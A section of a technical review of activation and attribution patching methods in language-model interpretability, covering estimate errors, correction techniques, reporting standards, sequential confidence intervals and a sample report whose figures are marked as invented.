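Attribution patching estimates the effects of MLP neurons more accurately when it uses their activations after the nonlinearity rather than before it. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4% after the nonlinearity and 35% before it. Exact patching gives the same result at either point, provided that both replacement values come from the same run, so the choice doesn't change the effect being estimated.

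### The head that fell to 27th place

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest exact effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the number in the published circuit, would have missed it. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to the exact value and moved the head up to 12th.

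Such changes near a cut-off explain how a correction can improve a circuit while hardly changing the overall ranking. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the estimate's top five heads included 70.1% of the five most important heads, and using five steps raised this share to 83.2%. On both tasks, a one-step correction hardly changed the rank correlation over all 144 heads.

### A warning score and what it costs

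Zhang and Wang also turn the curvature term into a reliability score by dividing it by the estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimated effect|)

Despite the score's name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates had errors that large. The score did much better after Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

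The sigmoid example shows both kinds of mistake. The score is about 4 in the first row, where the estimate is far too small, but it is still 3 in the second, where the estimate is nearly right. In the third row the score is 0, although the estimate is four times too large. The score only measures curvature at the starting point, so it doesn't reflect a bend further along.

Zhang and Wang propose calculating the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. They report that, in one setting, this keeps 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score's numerator is the correction, apart from its sign and a factor of 2, so calculating the score for a component already takes nearly all the computation needed to correct it.

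Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one step of the correction and ten for five steps, whereas patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. For a short list of candidate heads, exact patching takes less compute and has no approximation error.

An appendix describes a shortcut that computes one Hessian-vector product for all heads together. Each head's entry would then include its interactions with every other head as well as its own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports the size of those interactions for IOI with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. In the median case, their combined size was 77 times that of the head's own curvature. The shortcut would therefore not give the isolated effect that exact patching measures.

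### Correcting many estimates from a few exact measurements

The later paper takes a more practical approach. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many estimates on the same prompt are wrong in the same direction, so a small sample of exact measurements can reveal an error that the others share. In a layer of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron by attribution patching.
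2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, choosing them at random but with equal numbers from eight groups ordered by the size of the estimate.
3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
4. Measure another 192 neurons exactly, starting with the largest estimates.

The comparison below is for factual recall. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. The second-order correction and integrated gradients covered only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

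| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| Five-step second-order correction | 1.76% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.76% | 147 |
| Correction from a sample | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 53 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took three times as long as patching all 14,336 exactly. Even ordinary attribution patching had an error below 2% on neurons, which supports the view that linear estimates suit small components. This error can't be compared with the 15% to 61% errors for attention heads, because those covered only the five most important heads and used a different scale.

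The sample reduced the average error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with using the same time for exact checks alone. In two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma.

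Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, and averaging over more prompts doesn't remove these. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on 50 prompts, then used the errors in the estimates to correct each head's average estimated effect on 100 other prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error by 75–79% in two models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured heads only on prompts where the estimates were large. Where the correction helped, they project that it would have to be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements required.

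### Accurate estimates and the choices behind them

All of these tests use exact patching as the ground truth, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exact patching itself measures effects relative to a chosen intervention and metric. In the z² example, the second-order correction removes the error from both estimates, giving exactly 8 for denoising and 20 for the drop under noising, but it doesn't determine which number better describes the component's importance. Similarly, a perfect estimate of the noising effects in IOI would still make Name Mover 9.6 look harmful, because it looked harmful in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' exact measurements.

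The same choices also affect how accurate the estimate is. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 7.4% when they replaced a token with a random one, 16.1% when they resampled activations from another prompt and 18.3% when they used zeros. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* did notably worse on IOI under denoising than under noising, and had no satisfactory explanation.

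Low error in attribution patching is a poor reason to choose a corruption or metric. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 33% with the right answer's raw logit, 39% with the logit difference and 41% with the right answer's log probability. The raw logit has the lowest error of the three, but it also rises when a component adds the same amount to every token's logit, which leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

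## Proposed best practices and reporting standards

Even an accurate estimate can measure the wrong effect if the researcher chooses an unsuitable corruption, direction or metric. Several groups have published advice on these choices. The papers from 2023 and 2024 mostly discuss how to set up an experiment, while those from 2026 concentrate on what to record and report.

### Defaults for a first experiment

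Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by token swap whenever possible. A swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence, so it produces ordinary activations. They reserve Gaussian noise for prompts where no similar token exists or the replacement would have a different length. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results are very sensitive to the noise level, and that using slightly less noise than the original causal tracing experiments did can leave the model able to answer. Anyone who uses noise should therefore report its level and how far it lowered the metric.

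Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference as the metric and advise against probability, which can miss harmful components. They accept KL divergence as a reasonable choice for finding circuits. They also recommend patching single layers first and trying windows of layers only if the single-layer effects are small. When a prompt has several important tokens, they suggest corrupting different ones in turn.

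Some of these recommendations have better support than others. The argument against using probability as the metric is arithmetic, since a probability near zero can barely fall. The evidence against noise corruption is tentative and comes from one task. Token swaps don't guarantee ordinary activations in the patched run, which still combines parts of two prompts. Logit difference is a sensible starting point but not always the best metric, since it gave the least clean results on the docstring task.

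### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on patching direction depends on whether the researcher is looking for a circuit or testing one. Zhang and Nanda give no advice on direction.

When exploring, researchers start with large units such as the residual stream at one layer, then move to heads or neurons, and finally use path patching to find which components affect each other. Path patching is needed because ordinary patching can't distinguish two common cases: component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it.

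Keeping the clean and corrupted prompts similar at this stage also reduces a problem with each patching direction. Denoising tends to detect too few components, since restoring one is often not enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising tends to detect too many, since damage in many places can break the behaviour. When the prompts are similar, denoising has less to restore and noising does less damage.

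One proposed way to confirm a circuit is to use more varied prompts, noise all components outside the circuit and check that the behaviour persists. Accuracy is an acceptable metric here because it measures whether the model still gets the answer right. For exploration, the recommendation is to use at least one continuous metric that is roughly linear in the logits.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, because this takes little extra computation once the model has run. Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any one metric alone. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. They also check the logits of the two answers separately, to catch patches that merely damage the model. A metric can also measure something inside the model, such as a Name Mover head's attention to "Mary", which can help find the heads that control that attention.

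The table shows what each kind of result supports on their account.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising restores the behaviour | The patched activations are sufficient on these prompts | Which earlier components produced them |
| Denoising does nothing | They are not sufficient alone | Whether the model needs them |
| Noising breaks the behaviour | The model needs them on these prompts | Whether they are sufficient |
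| Noising does nothing | The model can manage without them | Whether a backup took over |

None of these results shows that a circuit is the smallest possible, and none applies to prompts of a different kind. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging circuits by both size and performance, since recovering 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

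Harmful components have been called an unsolved problem for scores that report a circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and harmful heads subtract 2.5, so the full model reaches 3.5. A circuit with just over half of the helpful contribution and no harmful heads can also reach 3.5 and score 100%. KL divergence penalises a circuit that overshoots the full model, but it can't detect omissions whose effects cancel exactly on every prompt.

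### Describing the method and the task

Miller and colleagues are more sceptical that a general default exists. Their one firm rule is that the test should match the circuit's description, including any token positions it specifies. Beyond that, they say that often no method is clearly correct. They ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform.

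A precise methods section needs to report more than the six choices in the survey. The IOI circuit's score also changed with the number of prompts used to compute each mean, the proportion of prompts in each name order, and whether the average was calculated before or after the ratio.

Miller and colleagues also recommend evaluating both average and worst-case performance, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. They warn against judging automated search methods by their overlap with a published circuit if its discoverers used a different ablation.

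### A checklist for reusing measured effects

The checklist from Kadu and colleagues is the most technical of the proposals. It is aimed at researchers who compare interventions, or who use an effect measured in one experiment to predict what happens in another. It has six items:

1. Declare the hypotheses under consideration and the coordinates that summarise each component before using any output to adjust either. Record when each decision was made.
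2. Record the internal states that the interventions reached, as well as the outputs.
3. Match the range of interventions before comparing two designs. Choose any coordinates that depend on data using separate prompts.
4. Test a fitted model on interventions it has not seen before trusting its error estimates.
5. To claim that an effect carries over when another component changes, measure the four-point contrast. Set the margins in advance, measure the numerical error, and report a comparison as unresolved if either side is too close to that error.
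6. Allow for measurements that vary by different amounts or share source prompts.

The second item is on the list because a researcher who patches head A directly sets only A's output. The output of a later head B still depends on what the network computes. The recorded states therefore determine which hypotheses the experiment could tell apart, and the researcher can check this before looking at any result.

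The third item comes from an easy mistake, which is to compare single and joint patching over different ranges. Kadu and colleagues moved single components from half a step before the clean activation to half a step beyond the other prompt's activation, where one step is the distance between the two. At first, they patched pairs of components using only activations from real prompts. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching seemed to constrain some difference between hypotheses less than single patching did. After they matched the ranges, the number fell to 9. Cubic terms explain much of this, because they grow quickly outside the normal range. At 1.5 steps, x³ is about 3.4 times its value at 1, and its square is over 11 times as large.

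They give similar reasons for items 4 and 6. Their cubic model had predicted the contrast badly. It also gave limits on the contrast's size, but the measured contrasts stayed within those limits at every tested state in only 12 of 31 runs. With one way of estimating the variance, they used the same model to reject additivity in 26 of the 31 runs on IOI heads and in none of the 28 control runs, which looked like a clear discovery. With five other ways, they also rejected it in 8 to 16 of the control runs.

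Because of the fifth item, the team reported its own comparison with control heads as unresolved. All 281 usable runs on IOI heads gave contrasts well above numerical error, compared with 111 of 268 control runs, but the team did not treat this difference as proof that the IOI heads interact more.

### Stating assumptions and reviewing work after publication

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow the econometric convention of disclosing identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal claim. They distinguish these assumptions from validation, such as a high faithfulness score, which shows that the output behaved as expected but not why.

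Under one set of proposed reporting standards, authors should state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

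In the original IOI paper, a dedicated assumptions section would state that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had already tested the first assumption without such a section, and reported that their circuit failed the completeness test.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to keep checking findings after publication. They propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results, criticisms and extensions too small for a paper, and where they debate and revise guidelines. They motivate the proposal with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly correct but that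 their methods made them impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues' draft procedure for auditing a patching study has ten steps. An auditor collects the model version, code, prompts and random seeds, and checks that the corruption is natural and changes the behaviour. The auditor also checks that the metric and the patched components fit the claim, reproduces some of the results, and repeats them with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts. The last step is to look for harmful or redundant components that could change the interpretation. The platform remains a proposal, and they acknowledge that they don't yet have the active users it would need.

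### Error guarantees that survive repeated looks

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop when the answer looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of runs in advance. If they stop when the interval looks favourable, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

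The method starts by defining the quantity to estimate:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, Y is the normalised effect, clipped to that range.

If the number of runs n is fixed and δ is the permitted chance of error, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends this far on either side of the average:

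√( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

The simpler version of Asiaee's method allows results to be checked repeatedly by dividing the permitted error, δ, among all possible stopping points. It replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at run n. These shares add up to δ over all n, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. This makes the interval wider. After 2,000 runs at 95% confidence, it extends 0.070 on either side, compared with 0.030 for an interval calculated only once.

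A second version is much more efficient when scores vary little. To test whether the mean recovery exceeds 0.90, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the scores will be higher than that. After each run, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − 0.90)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the true mean were 0.90, the bets would be fair, and the chance that the capital ever reached 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out 0.90 with 95% confidence as soon as the capital reaches 20, whenever that happens. If every score were 0.97 and λ stayed at 0.5, the capital would grow by 3.5% per run and pass 20 after 88 runs.

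Asiaee tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by restoring clean activations to sets of heads in the corrupted run. The table gives the number of runs the betting method needed to establish each threshold at 95% confidence.

| Heads restored | Mean recovery | Runs to establish 0.90 | Runs to establish 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
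| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

For the 13 heads, the simpler method needed 1,875 runs to establish 0.90 and couldn't establish 0.95 within 2,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over the stated prompts and interventions. If the researcher always restores the same heads in the same way, the population of interventions has one member. A different corruption defines a new quantity and requires a new test. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a digit classifier's hidden layer from 512 units to 256 and compared it with the original while swapping internal values between images. Each swap probability defines a different population of interventions. One reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

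A high average also doesn't rule out serious failures. A mean of 0.97 could come from full recovery on 97% of prompts and none on the other 3%. Capping scores at 1 hides overshooting, so a circuit that recovered 150% on every prompt would get a perfect score. The result for the three Name Mover heads doesn't mean that the rest of the circuit is unnecessary, because denoising can miss every earlier step.

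The method also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they give those results less weight. Suppose an intervention makes up 1% of the stated population but researchers sample it 15.7% of the time. Each of its results then gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or about 0.06, so the average still describes the original population. In Asiaee's tests, this rarely saved time. Random sampling needed a median of 88 runs to show that one reduced network fell below a threshold, while sampling guided by earlier failures needed 118. Showing that another network was above a threshold took a median of 1,217 runs with random sampling and 3,800 with guided sampling.

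Picking the best of many results requires a further correction. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small can divide the permitted error by 144. The gambler's capital must then reach 2,880 instead of 20, which takes about 2.7 times as many runs if it grows at the same rate.

### Where the proposals conflict

Zhang and Nanda recommend a particular corruption and metric, while Lan and colleagues want results repeated under several corruptions, metrics and prompt distributions. Asiaee likewise recommends reporting a small family of intervention distributions. A single default makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever method gives the result they want, but it can miss half of the mechanism, as corrupting only the second "John" did in IOI.

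Trying many methods increases the risk of a false detection. Four corruptions, three metrics and two directions give 24 results for each component. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one would be 71%. Real results are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a researcher who reports only the best of the 24 can still mislead readers.

The two approaches are compatible if the researcher names one main setting in advance and reports all the others as checks, which would also satisfy the first item in Kadu and colleagues' checklist. The checks need interpretation, though, because some settings test different things. For example, if a head matters when the repeated name changes but not when all the names change, the difference doesn't mean that the finding failed a robustness check.

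It is harder to make results comparable while also choosing methods that suit each question. Lan and colleagues want different laboratories to express their claims in the same terms and in a form that software can check. Miller and colleagues would choose different ablations for different questions about the same task. Requiring the same ablation for every question would make the numbers look comparable but would make some experiments worse.

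A common reporting format would avoid most of this problem. MIAME, a standard for gene-expression experiments and one of the precedents that Lan and colleagues cite, specifies the minimum that researchers must report. The same approach would let patching studies use different methods and still show readers where those methods differ. Where a direct comparison matters, researchers could run one shared setting as well as the one that suits their question.

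### Cost and false assurance

Extra metrics take almost no additional compute, but every extra corruption requires new runs of the model. Patching 144 heads on 500 prompts takes 72,000 runs, and five more corruptions would add 360,000. That's manageable for GPT-2 small but a serious obstacle for a large model. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing becomes computationally prohibitive at the largest scale.

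Some of the proposals take less compute than they seem to. The four-point contrast needs two extra runs for each combination tested, and the betting method needed little more than 100 runs to establish a recovery of 0.90 for the IOI heads. A researcher could also search once with the main setting and test only the leading components under the alternatives. Testing ten heads under five more corruptions would take 25,000 runs, instead of 360,000 for all the heads. However, this would miss any component that appears only under an alternative, as two of the three Name Movers did when Zhang and Nanda changed the corrupted tokens. A better way to save compute would be to run each alternative on all heads with a small number of prompts.

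A more serious objection is that checklists and certificates could make weak work look rigorous. Lin and Liu accept that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should be one part of an evaluation and never a definitive test. Asiaee states that the method can't show whether a metric captures the mechanism of interest. All three acknowledge limits, but they leave reviewers with the difficult task of judging whether the work is rigorous.

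An example from Lan and colleagues shows how easily a rule can replace judgement. In their invented medical study, certain components raise the probability that a model labels a patient's case "urgent". An auditor rejects the causal claim because the components don't raise the logit of "urgent" relative to "non urgent". If those were the only two possible outputs, the probability would depend only on the logit difference, and the two metrics couldn't disagree in this way. The components must therefore raise the logit of "urgent" relative to other tokens in the vocabulary, perhaps by making the model more likely to give a label at all. The effect may be real, even though the study misdescribed the components' role.

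Lan and colleagues also answer the objection that standards would restrict a young and fast-changing field. They propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and argue that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last. Their answer is reasonable for reporting requirements, which are easy to change, but less convincing for fixed thresholds or preferred ablations, since researchers still disagree about what those should be.

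### Do papers follow the advice?

The evidence is thin. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers, and none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two. But Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. All ten papers also appeared before the proposal, so the audit can't measure compliance with it.

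They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally reveal a section in the main text, and they agreed only 57% of the time on how well each paper disclosed its assumptions.

Papers still differ in whether they follow the older advice. Kadu et al. and Asiaee both measure logit difference on IOI, but Park and Jo combined noise corruption with a probability metric in 2026. These examples don't show how common each choice is.

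### A sample report

The report below applies the proposals to a hypothetical experiment on head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head in GPT-2 small. Every result marked † is invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does head 8.6 carry information about which name is repeated to the end of the sentence? |
| Status | Confirmatory. We chose the head after a search over all 144 heads on 500 other prompts, and fixed all settings below before this test. |
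| Prompts | 600 pairs from 15 IOI templates, 40 per template, half in each name order. We excluded none. Code, prompts and seeds are public. |
| Corruption | Token swap: the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the answer changes from "Mary" to "John". |
| Direction | Denoising |
| Replacement value | The head's output on the paired clean prompt |
| Reference set | None for the main result. The mean-ablation check uses 1,500 prompts with three unrelated names, 100 per template, and a separate mean for each template and position. |
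| Component and position | The head's whole output, at the final token only. All later components receive the change. |
| Metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John", or the equivalent names |
| Averaging | We average the logit differences over all prompts, then calculate the normalised effect. |
| Result | Clean 3.4†, corrupted −3.5†, patched −2.2†. The effect is 1.3† logits (95% interval 1.2 to 1.4†, calculated once), or 0.19† after normalisation. Averaging the ratios for individual prompts gives 0.21†. |
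| Spread | The middle half of the effects runs from 0.7† to 1.9†. The lowest is −1.4†, and 44† of the 600 are negative. |
| Other metrics | The logit of "Mary" rises by 0.8† and that of "John" falls by 0.5†. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.03† to 0.07†. KL divergence from the clean run falls from 1.9† to 1.3†. |
| Controls | The largest effect among the 20 heads in layers 7 and 8 that are not S-Inhibition Heads is 0.1†. Replacing head 8.6's output with an identical copy has an effect of 0.0†. |
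| Alternative settings | Noising with the same prompts: drop of 1.1†. Gaussian noise on the second "John", at three standard deviations: gain of 0.8†. Random names in place of the first "John" and "Mary": gain of 0.0†. Three unrelated names: gain of 0.0† under denoising, drop of 1.2† under noising. Mean ablation in the clean run: drop of 0.9†. We ran no other settings. |
| Main assumption | The patch works through pathways that the model uses on ordinary prompts. Clamping later MLP neurons to their usual ranges reduces the effect only from 1.3† to 1.2†, but this check can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. |
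| Claim | On IOI prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, restoring head 8.6's output at the final token recovers about a fifth† of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. |
| Not claimed | That the head acts directly on the logits, that its effect stays the same when other heads change, or that larger models work in the same way |

The report needs to include the two gains of 0.0, even though they seem to count against the head. Without them, a reader might expect the gain of 1.3 under any corruption of an IOI prompt. The gains are 0.0 because an S-Inhibition Head can't restore a name that the corrupted prompt no longer contains.
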